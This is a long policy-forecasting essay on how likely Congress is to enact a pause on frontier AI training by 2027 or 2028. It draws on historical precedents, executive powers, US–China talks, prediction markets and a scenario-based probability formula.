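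The response to the Gulf spill, which began with an explosion that killed 11 workers, showed that even an agency with clear authority can have trouble enforcing a halt. A federal judge blocked the Interior Department's six-month drilling moratorium in June 2010. The department issued a new one in July and lifted it in October. The House passed a drilling safety bill 209 to 193 two weeks after BP capped the well, but the Senate never voted on it.

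The 737 MAX case is the most useful for predicting what Trump might do. The two crashes killed 346 people, and on March 13, 2019, he personally announced that the United States would ground the plane. China had grounded it two days earlier, and most other countries had followed. Trump can therefore accept a halt that hurts a major American company when the deaths are recent, the product is clearly a suspected cause, and the United States is almost alone in allowing it.

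But Boeing kept building the 737 MAX until January 2020, storing hundreds of finished aircraft that airlines couldn't fly because of the grounding. Similarly, if a released AI model caused a disaster, Trump could order or persuade the company to withdraw it, and the company could keep training its next model.

The *Exxon Valdez* law is a partial exception to the pattern because it contained a moratorium. Besides setting rules on tankers and liability, it barred the Interior Department from approving drilling off North Carolina until at least October 1991. Two oil companies had already paid $156 million for leases there, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ordered the government to return the money. So Congress has used a disaster law to stop private activity, but only by withholding a permit that the companies already needed, as with its offshore leasing riders.

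The political scientist Thomas Birkland compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). He found that a disaster has more influence on policy when organized groups are ready to use it. An AI disaster would therefore help advocates of a pause, who now have a bill ready, but it would help advocates of audits and licensing at least as much.

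The date of a disaster would matter too. Congress took 15 to 21 months to pass laws after Three Mile Island, the *Exxon Valdez* spill and the 737 MAX crashes. At that pace, a disaster would have to happen by about September 2027 to produce a law before the end of 2028. If Congress acted as fast as it did in 1962 and 2001, a disaster as late as the summer of 2028 could still lead to a law in time. By then, many Republicans would also have less reason to fear a primary challenge.

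### What the 2026 incidents changed

The Hugging Face breach and the similar incidents that followed had much more effect on what executives and Democrats asked for than on what Congress did. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that even a 0.1% risk of catastrophe was unacceptable, and he called for rapid incident reporting and secure channels between governments, Scripps News reported. The White House followed with its voluntary accord and a task force. No frontier AI safety bill has passed either chamber since, no Republican in Congress has endorsed a pause, and the leading companies have kept developing new models.

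The day before Altman spoke, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". He sounded more worried on November 20, when he said, "Problem is, it may be too super," and announced that he and Xi Jinping would set up joint guardrails. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) described this as a new move for him and noted that it came amid a series of technology outages, after which he replaced the White House cyber director.

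Those outages are weak evidence of how Trump would respond to an AI disaster. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had found no sign that a cyberattack caused them. The outages do suggest that disruption at home can get his attention even when nobody has shown that AI is responsible.

On November 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Chinese models for any AI-based attacks and said the best defense was for American labs "to continue at the frontier" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). If criminals used a Chinese model to shut down American hospitals, the Trump administration would probably make the same argument against a pause, and many Republicans would find it convincing. They might ban Chinese models or tighten chip controls while urging American companies to move faster.

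The incident most likely to lead to a pause would be one in which an American company lost control of an unreleased model and people died as a result. Rules on releases would not have prevented it, and nobody could blame China. Even then, Congress might target only the company responsible. Members would have a stronger reason to stop the whole industry if several companies had the same fault, or if investigators could not explain what had gone wrong.

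A large death toll would make a pause more likely only if the cause was clear. Investigators knew within days of the second 737 MAX crash that the two flights had followed similar paths. After a major cyberattack, investigators might need months to establish which model was involved, who was using it and whether an older model could have done the same damage. AI companies could use that time to lobby for a narrower response.

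### Could a president stop AI training without Congress?

In the usual pattern, an agency imposes the halt, but no federal agency clearly has the authority to stop a private company from training a model on American soil. The executive branch could interpret several laws broadly to claim that authority, and the export controls used against Anthropic in June 2026 are the best guide to how far those laws might reach.

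Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick acted through an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for exports it could otherwise make freely. He cited the risk of foreign military use and a legal power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026).

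Both grounds were new in this setting. The department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, and it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still pending in Congress, which suggests that some members thought it lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

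The letter covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it came closer to stopping development than it first appears. These employees could not legally use Mythos 5 without a license until Lutnick exempted them from that restriction two weeks later. Frontier companies employ many foreign researchers, so an order that kept them away from every new model would seriously disrupt training, but it would not halt it, because American employees could continue the work.

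Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warned that a series of such orders could in effect become a rule without the public process that normally precedes one. That informality would help a president act fast in an emergency, but it would also let him stop just as fast, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic in June.

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, gives the president broad power to direct industry for national defense. Joe Biden used it to make AI companies report on their training. According to Lawfare, Congress wrote the act's main powers for steel mills and tank factories, and they fit disputes over AI safety poorly. The act lets the president allocate scarce materials and facilities. A president might try to use that authority to move computing power from training to military work, but this would be an awkward way to stop training.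 The law's last extension ran only through September 2026, so a president could use it after that only if Congress renews it.

Another law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, lets the president block transactions in property in which foreigners have an interest. Several AI companies have foreign investors, so government lawyers could argue that the law covers them. But the law is meant for threats from abroad, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that it did not authorize Trump's tariffs. The justices might read it just as narrowly if he used it to stop training by American companies.

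A president could still halt training for a while with an order of doubtful legality. In April 1952, Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him, but by then the government had held the mills for almost eight weeks. An AI company whose model had just caused deaths might also decide not to challenge the order in court.

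After a disaster, Trump would probably start by asking AI companies to stop training voluntarily for a few weeks. Six technology companies signed his accord in September, and OpenAI limited a release at his administration's request in June. Executives would have strong reasons to agree, including the risk of being blamed for a second disaster. A voluntary stop would relieve the immediate pressure on Congress, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's pause in licensing did in 1979.

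If the companies refused or the courts blocked an order, Trump might have to ask Congress for authority. That makes legislation more likely after an AI disaster than after a plane crash, since the executive branch could not handle the emergency alone. But a president asking for authority would want to decide when to use it, so Congress would probably pass something like the emergency clauses of the FRONTIER Act or the SAFE AI draft. Neither would count as a pause.

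Congress has more reason to order a halt itself when it doesn't trust the president to do so. It wrote the 1992 nuclear test moratorium into law because George H. W. Bush wanted to keep testing. Democrats would have the same reason after an AI disaster, since Trump could decline to use a new emergency power if Congress gave him one. They would still need his signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. He would be most likely to sign a short automatic pause, lasting perhaps 90 days while investigators worked.

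### Where talks between the United States and China stand

American and Chinese officials are discussing how to warn each other about AI incidents and how to test models, but neither government has publicly proposed a halt to frontier training. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi established a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the two governments described both steps in nearly identical terms, except that the White House called the technology "super intelligence".

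After the summit, Trump ruled out going further, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He claimed that the United States led China by at least a year and said that China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind.

*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that on November 10 Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for evaluating advanced models before release. This exchange could make a later agreement easier, because each side would need to know what the other meant by a dangerous model. It would not require either side to slow down.

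After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent announced an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included it. The understanding extends an agreement Xi and Biden reached in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent also said the new understanding would not affect the competition over AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

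Trump was vaguer about the joint guardrails. According to Frudd, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". That condition would almost certainly rule out a long pause, but it might allow a short one or an agreement on testing.

The two leaders may meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December. Their record suggests another meeting would produce another promise to talk. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, said Beijing's aim was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking", according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Kuo was describing the whole relationship, including trade and Taiwan, but his description also fits the AI talks.

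### What China says about the danger and about limits

Chinese officials increasingly describe loss of control over AI as a real danger, but they have not concluded that development should stop. In Shenzhen, Xi called for China and the United States to jointly guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's newest AI safety framework includes a warning that the technology may show a "self-accelerating trend" (Thorbecke, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, 2026), which sounds close to Amodei's concern about recursive self-improvement.

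The strongest warning came on November 16, when an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, said that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay did not call for slowing AI development, and some readers may take it as the journal's view rather than a change in policy.

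Chinese companies have not slowed down either. Zhipu, one of the country's leading developers, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to the same post. American opponents of a pause could quote that phrase more effectively than supporters could quote *Qiushi*.

When American executives called for slower AI progress in September, China's response was hostile. China Daily, a state newspaper, called their statements a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and Global Times accused Anthropic of following a "Cold War playbook", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. A foreign ministry spokesman criticized fearmongering and confrontation. Part of the complaint was that the proposals excluded China, since Amodei wanted companies in democratic countries to coordinate first. China might respond better to a proposal that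 included it from the start.

Even so, the two countries would want different terms. If both froze development today, China would stay behind, so it would probably want something in return, such as access to better chips. The United States is instead tightening its chip controls, and its latest rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. An agreement that eased those controls could lose the Republican votes that a joint halt was supposed to attract.

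China also regulates AI differently. CNA reports that China relies on legal duties for developers, state-backed standards and outside testing, and has not proposed putting independent monitors inside companies. Chinese developers release many models whose parameters anyone can download, and a halt to training would not remove the copies already released. The two governments could therefore agree to test whether models can help with biological weapons or hacking much sooner than they could agree on a halt that inspectors could verify.

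### Would an agreement need Congress?

Trump could agree with Xi to stop frontier training without asking Congress, but he would need either the companies' cooperation or legal authority to enforce the halt at home. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that a president cannot by himself make a treaty obligation binding in domestic law if the treaty does not have that effect and Congress has not passed a law to carry it out. An informal agreement with Xi would have even less legal force than the treaty in that case.

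The way such an agreement reached private companies would determine whether it counted as a pause enacted by Congress:

- If the companies promised Trump that they would stop, training could halt within days, but Congress would have enacted nothing.
- If Trump submitted a formal treaty, two thirds of the senators voting would have to approve it. The House would not vote, so approval of the treaty alone would not count either.
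- If Congress passed a law to carry out the agreement, and the law itself stopped training, it would count.

An international agreement that restricts private industry requires a new law if the government doesn't already have the power to carry it out. The United States joined the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, after the Senate approved it 83 to 0 in March 1988. The Environmental Protection Agency could limit American production of these chemicals that August because an existing law gave it the power. The Chemical Weapons Convention required a new law because the government needed authority to let international inspectors into private chemical plants. The United States signed the convention in January 1993, the Senate approved it 74 to 26 in April 1997, and Congress passed the law in October 1998.

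An AI agreement with China would resemble the Chemical Weapons Convention, since it would need inspections and no agency can clearly order training to stop. Almost six years passed between the United States signing that convention and Congress passing the law to implement it. But Congress can move much faster when both parties support an agreement. Richard Nixon signed a five-year limit on nuclear missiles with the Soviet Union in May 1972, and Congress approved it by joint resolution that September, with a Senate vote of 88 to 2. Nixon needed that approval because a 1961 law requires any agreement that limits American armaments to be made by treaty or authorized by an act of Congress. Members could argue that the same law covers AI systems the Pentagon relies on.

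China would also have a reason to want a law, because voluntary promises to Trump could lapse when he leaves office in January 2029. Barack Obama agreed to limits on Iran's nuclear program in 2015 without submitting the deal as a treaty, and Trump withdrew from it in 2018. American companies might prefer a law too, because it would bind their domestic rivals and protect them from antitrust suits over stopping together.

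If Trump asked Congress for a law to carry out a verified joint halt with China, the votes would be fairly easy to find. Most Democrats would have trouble opposing it, and his support would free Republicans to vote for it. The objection about China, now Republicans' best argument against a pause, would be much weaker. An agreement is therefore a more promising route to a pause than a veto override. But Trump and Xi would first have to agree on a halt, which neither has proposed, and then on how to verify it, early enough for Congress to act in 2028.

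A disaster could make such an agreement more likely. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over missiles in Cuba in October 1962. They agreed to set up a hotline the following June, and in August 1963 they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 that September. But negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958, monitoring stations could detect most of the tests it banned, and both countries kept testing underground. American and Chinese officials have already agreed to create a hotline, but they have not begun to negotiate a pause in AI development.

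## What forecasters say and how to work out an estimate

A pause on frontier AI has about a 2% chance of becoming law by the end of 2028, and about a 0.6% chance by the end of 2027. Both figures rest on judgments about Congress, Trump and events that are hard to predict, and a reader who disagrees with an input can change it and recalculate. Most published forecasts are higher, but they are for events that are easier to bring about than a pause.

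### What the existing forecasts measure

Polymarket and Kalshi are exchanges where people bet money on future events. A contract usually pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 9 cents implies a chance of about 9%. Metaculus combines people's predictions without betting, and Manifold runs markets that use play money.

The figures below come from two ClearMarket questions, *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* and *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?*; the Metaculus question *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* and Metaculus question lists from October 2025 and June 2026; and the Manifold market *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law*.

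| Question | Platform | Date of forecast | Chance | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the US enact an AI safety bill before 2027? | Polymarket | June 3, 2026 | 9% | $99,437 traded |
| Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026? | Kalshi | June 3, 2026 | 17% | $7,123 traded |
| Will the US enact an AI safety statute or executive order in 2026? | Metaculus | July 2026 | 21% | 820 forecasters |
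| Will a federal law, regulation or executive order mandate safety checks for AI models before January 20, 2029? | Metaculus | October 2025 | 25% | 114 forecasters |
| Will the US government have formal veto power over frontier AI deployment before 2028? | Metaculus | October 2025 | 10% | 128 forecasters |
| Will the US and China agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029? | Metaculus | June 2026 | 9% | 144 forecasters |
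| Will Congress restrict AI models above a certain size or amount of compute before January 3, 2027? | Manifold | October 2025 | 13% | 21 traders |

None of these questions is specifically about whether Congress will order companies to stop training. Polymarket's would resolve to yes if a new law banned creating or releasing specific AI systems, limited how developers train them or how people use them, or required human oversight. A law that kept chatbots out of one kind of customer service could be enough. Kalshi's rules leave out human oversight but add trade restrictions, so a law that stopped American companies from selling AI products to a particular country could count.

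The Polymarket question also requires that the president has "signed" the bill. Read literally, this excludes a pause enacted over Trump's veto, or one that became law after ten days without his signature, as the digital currency ban did in July. Kalshi only requires that a bill become law.

Traders set these prices with very little money. The Polymarket price was 28% in mid-May, when traders had exchanged $98,173 in total, according to Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*. By June 3 it had fallen to 9% on less than $1,300 of additional trading. Orrery's *The market moved* reports that on one day in May, the price dropped seven points on $151.51 of trading.

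Both June prices predate the Hugging Face breach, and both contracts expire in a few weeks. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported on September 16 that the chance to act before the midterms had essentially gone. In December 2025, the consensus forecast in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was a 1% chance that a law regulating AI systems would pass by the end of the month. Polymarket's contract for 2025 resolved to no, according to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?*. All these forecasts concern the 119th Congress, so they are weak evidence about the next one.

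The Metaculus question on safety checks has almost the right deadline, but an executive order or an agency's regulation would satisfy it, and companies could pass the checks and keep training. Federal veto power over deployment would let the government halt a release. Forecasters made both predictions before the summer's incidents and the midterms, and would probably give higher numbers today.

The Manifold market on compute limits is closer to the question, since a pause would probably use a compute threshold. But an audit requirement for models above 10^26 operations would also count, and the market is weak evidence because only 21 people have bet on it, using play money. In January 2025, Manifold traders also gave a 5% chance that an international pause on large training runs would be in effect at the start of 2028, according to a list on *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a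 pause on large training runs*. Such a pause might not involve Congress.

Even questions with "pause" or "moratorium" in the title can be about something other than Congress pausing AI development. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* showed a Kalshi price of 13% in June 2026, but that contract concerns voluntary decisions by four companies. Anthropic's postponement of its next training run might already satisfy it. Forecasters gave a 0.1% chance to the moratorium in Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025), but that moratorium was the proposed ban on state AI laws.

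### The data center market that reached 92.5%

In December 2025 Polymarket opened a market called *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?* (2025). The price was 25.5% around March 12, 2026, according to PolyPulse's page of the same name. Two weeks later Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their federal moratorium bill. By May, after about $50,000 of trading, the price on Polymarket's page was 92.5%. Anyone who saw only the title and price could have concluded that Congress was about to stop data center construction.

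Traders were betting on something much easier to achieve than a pause by Congress. The rules covered a moratorium on new AI data centers "anywhere in the United States", so action by a single state could decide the bet. More than a dozen states were considering bills. According to the law firm Troutman (2026), more than 100 localities had already enacted moratoria over the previous year.

The market may have stayed open despite those local moratoria because its rules required a "bill" that "passed into law", and a county ordinance may not be a bill. The same wording could exclude the country's first statewide moratorium, which New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed by executive order in July. The order stopped state permits for large new data centers for up to a year, according to AP's *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026). The legislature had passed its own moratorium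 bill, which Hochul had until the end of the year to sign, veto or send back for changes, WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026) reported. Maine's governor had vetoed a similar bill.

Disputes over wording like this are common. *Mantic Monday*, a column on forecasting, describes how American forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president in January 2026, yet Polymarket ruled that this was not an invasion because its rules required an attempt to control territory. On Kalshi a staff member decides such cases, while on Polymarket the holders of a cryptocurrency vote on them. A market on an AI pause would face many similar disputes, such as whether to count a law that halted releases, or one that let an official halt training.

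### The formula

A pause has to get through Congress and then past the president. Let *p* be the chance that both chambers pass a bill containing a pause, *s* the chance that such a bill becomes law without an override, and *v* the chance that Congress overrides Trump if he vetoes it. The chance of enactment is then:

**p × [s + (1 − s) × v]**

Here *s* covers both Trump signing the bill and the bill becoming law because he takes no action for ten days while Congress is in session. If he blocks the bill after Congress has adjourned, Congress can't override him, and the estimate of *v* has to account for that. A pause passed as a rider on another bill counts toward *p* just as a separate bill would.

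All three numbers depend heavily on what happens in the next two years, so the calculation uses three scenarios:

- **A major AI disaster.** An AI system clearly causes dozens of deaths or tens of billions of dollars in damage, early enough for Congress to respond before the deadline.
- **An agreement with China.** Trump and Xi agree to halt frontier training in both countries, again early enough for Congress to act. A disaster that leads to such an agreement belongs here.
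- **Ordinary politics.** Neither of these happens. More incidents like the Hugging Face breach would still be ordinary politics.

Each cell below gives a low, a middle and a high value, in percent. They are judgments, not measurements.

| Input | Ordinary politics | Major AI disaster | Agreement with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the scenario, end of 2028 | 94.5 / 83 / 65 | 5 / 15 / 30 | 0.5 / 2 / 5 |
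| Chance of the scenario, end of 2027 | 97.9 / 92.5 / 83 | 2 / 7 / 15 | 0.1 / 0.5 / 2 |
| *p*, end of 2028 | 0.5 / 2 / 6 | 3 / 10 / 25 | 10 / 25 / 50 |
| *p*, end of 2027 | 0.2 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 5 / 15 | 5 / 15 / 35 |
| *s*, both deadlines | 10 / 25 / 40 | 25 / 50 / 70 | 80 / 90 / 95 |
| *v*, both deadlines | 3 / 10 / 20 | 10 / 20 / 35 | 10 / 20 / 40 |

### Reasons for the inputs

**How likely the scenarios are.** The AI break-ins of 2026 did not cause harm on the scale of a major disaster. The low value of 5% is based on the assumption that companies mostly learn from them, and the high value of 30% is based on Amodei's warning about a more capable swarm of agents. The middle value is closer to the low one because a disaster would also have to be traceable to AI. For the 2027 deadline, the disaster would have to happen within months, which cuts the chance by about half.

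Metaculus' 9% for a US–China agreement is a ceiling for the third scenario, because even a modest limit on frontier development would count. In July 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) gave a 19% chance that both countries would join an AI treaty by 2030, but a treaty that only monitored development would count. A halt is much harder to agree on, and Trump has ruled out "putting on brakes". The middle value of 2% is based on between a fifth and a quarter of the agreements Metaculus' forecasters had in mind including a halt. The high value corresponds to more than half including one, and the low value to hardly any.

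**Whether Congress passes a pause (*p*).** The Clarity Act, a bill to regulate crypto markets, gives some idea of how hard it is to get a bill through the Senate. The House passed it 294 to 134 in July 2025, and the Trump administration was pushing senators to advance it in September 2026. Traders still gave it only a 32% chance of getting more than 60 votes in the Senate that year (Frances, 2026, *CLARITY Act Odds Fall From 47% to 32% Across Senate Ladder*). By October 10 they gave it a 5% chance of becoming law (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Polymarket puts the U.S. Clarity Act's odds of passage at just 5%*).

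Supporters of a pause have two years, while the crypto bill was running out of time. But the crypto bill had the support of the president, the House and a rich industry, and a pause has none of these yet. A middle estimate of 2% therefore seems about right for ordinary politics. The high estimate of 6% assumes that Democrats make a short halt one of their main demands in a spending deal, and the low estimate assumes that their leaders never seriously try to pass one. Half of the 2% falls in 2027, because that autumn is the best opportunity in ordinary politics.

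After a disaster, Congress would probably prefer new rules and emergency powers to a halt, as it has before. The middle value of 10% allows for the chance that members order a halt themselves because no agency clearly has the power to. The low value of 3% assumes that the companies stop voluntarily after the disaster. The high value of 25% assumes a disaster that investigators can't explain and that could have happened at any of the leading companies.

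After an agreement with China, Congress would have the votes to enact a pause, but Trump might accept promises from the companies instead of a law. The middle estimate of 25% for the chance of a law after an agreement assumes that he usually would. The chance would be nearer 50% if China insisted on an American law that outlasted his presidency, and nearer 10% if China accepted his word.

**Whether Trump lets it become law (*s*).** The value in ordinary politics is 25%, even though Trump opposes any slowdown, because *s* applies only to bills that have already passed both chambers. A pause that had got past a filibuster would have some Republican support, and it would probably be short or part of a bill Trump wanted. George H. W. Bush signed the nuclear test moratorium in those circumstances. The low value of 10% applies if Trump treats a pause as a matter of principle, and the high value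 of 40% applies if he is willing to bargain over it.

After a disaster, Trump might sign a brief halt, much as he grounded the 737 MAX, or he might blame one company and let the others continue. The estimated chance that he would sign is therefore 50%, falling to 25% if he sees a halt as a defeat and rising to 70% if Republican voters are demanding one. He would almost certainly sign a law to carry out his own agreement with Xi. There is a 5% to 20% chance that he would not, because Congress might add provisions he opposes.

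**Whether Congress overrides a veto (*v*).** Congress has overridden about 7% of regular vetoes since 1789. The middle value of 10% is slightly higher because Democrats will have large majorities and Trump's hold on his party should weaken in 2028. The low value of 3% assumes that Republicans stay as loyal to Trump as they were over his two vetoes of December 2025. The high value of 20% is still well below the share of George W. Bush's vetoes that Congress overrode in his last two years, but those bills sent money to constituents.

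A disaster would roughly double the middle value, because it would give Republicans a reason to defy Trump that their voters would understand. The low value is for the case where they rally around him instead, and the high value is for the case where they fear being blamed for the next disaster. A veto after an agreement with China would mean that Trump had turned against his own deal or disliked something attached to it. The values for that case are guesses from 10% to 40%, and they hardly affect the result.

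### The result

For the end of 2028, the middle inputs work out as follows:

- Ordinary politics: 2% × (25% + 75% × 10%) = 0.65%. Multiplied by the 83% chance of the scenario, this adds 0.54 percentage points.
- Major AI disaster: 10% × (50% + 50% × 20%) = 6%. Multiplied by 15%, this adds 0.90 points.
- Agreement with China: 25% × (90% + 10% × 20%) = 23%. Multiplied by 2%, this adds 0.46 points.

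The total is 1.9%, or about one chance in 50. The next table gives the same calculation for both deadlines and all three sets of inputs, with each scenario's contribution in percentage points. The figures are rounded.

| Deadline and inputs | Ordinary politics | Disaster | Agreement with China | Total chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2028, low | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.15% |
| End of 2028, middle | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 1.9% |
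| End of 2028, high | 2.03 | 6.04 | 2.43 | 10.5% |
| End of 2027, low | 0.02 | 0.01 | Under 0.01 | 0.04% |
| End of 2027, middle | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.6% |
| End of 2027, high | 1.29 | 1.81 | 0.68 | 3.8% |

The disaster and the agreement have a combined 17% chance of happening by the end of 2028, but they account for about 70% of the middle estimate. If a major AI disaster happened tomorrow, the estimate would rise from about 2% to at least 6%, partly because Congress would have almost the full two years to respond. If Trump and Xi announced a halt, it would rise to about 23%.

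The low and high totals are extremes, because either one would require every input to be wrong in the same direction. A more realistic range for the probability of a pause by the end of 2028 is about 0.5% to 5%.

### Which input matters most

The table below changes one input or group of inputs at a time and keeps everything else at its middle value. When the chance of a disaster or an agreement changes, the chance of ordinary politics is adjusted to keep the total at 100%.

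| What changes | Result with the low value | Result with the high value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* after a disaster | 1.3% | 3.2% |
| *p* in ordinary politics | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| Chance of a disaster | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Chance of an agreement with China | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| *p* after an agreement with China | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| *s* in all three scenarios | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| *v* in all three scenarios | 1.7% | 2.1% |

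The estimate depends most on the chance that Congress passes a pause after a disaster. It would be 0.6% if *p* were low in all three scenarios and 4.8% if *p* were high in all three, which is the main reason for the range of 0.5% to 5%. The errors in *p* could easily be in the same direction, since a Congress more willing to stop the industry in ordinary times would also be more willing after a disaster.

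Even if Trump let every pause that reached him become law, so that no override was needed, the total would rise only to 3.7% with the same values of *p*. This understates his influence, because his opposition is one reason *p* is so low. Members don't want to spend months on a bill he will veto, and many Republicans would vote for a pause only with his approval.

The inputs also depend on one another, so changing *p* alone can give a misleading estimate. Suppose Democrats ended the filibuster and this raised *p* in ordinary politics from 2% to 8%. The extra bills would pass with few or no Republican votes, and Trump would veto nearly all of them. If one in 50 of the extra bills became law, the chance of enactment in ordinary politics would rise only from 0.65% to 0.77%.

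### Why the estimate is below the base rate and the markets

Past attempts to stop private technology suggested a starting estimate of about 5%, with a range of 2% to 10%. The formula's estimate of 1.9% is just below that range, mostly because it accounts for Trump's opposition more fully than the starting estimate did. The formula also includes the chance of a disaster or an agreement with China, which raises the estimate from 0.65% to 1.9%.

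The base rate depends on the imaginary success that Laplace's rule adds. The scenario method requires more guesses, and because they are explicit, they are easier to dispute, but they are not necessarily more accurate. Someone who trusts the historical record more than these guesses could reasonably estimate 3% or 4%.

This estimate differs from the markets' mostly because they count different measures. A 2% chance would make a pause about one-twelfth as likely as mandatory safety checks, which Metaculus' forecasters put at 25%. That seems plausible, because a president can order some checks without Congress and the largest AI companies accept them.

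A market on exactly the right question would probably overstate such a small chance. If a pause by the end of 2028 traded at 5 cents, someone certain that it would not happen could pay 95 cents to receive $1 in about 25 months, a return of roughly 2.5% a year. Few people would bother to push the price down for that return unless the exchange also paid interest on their stake.
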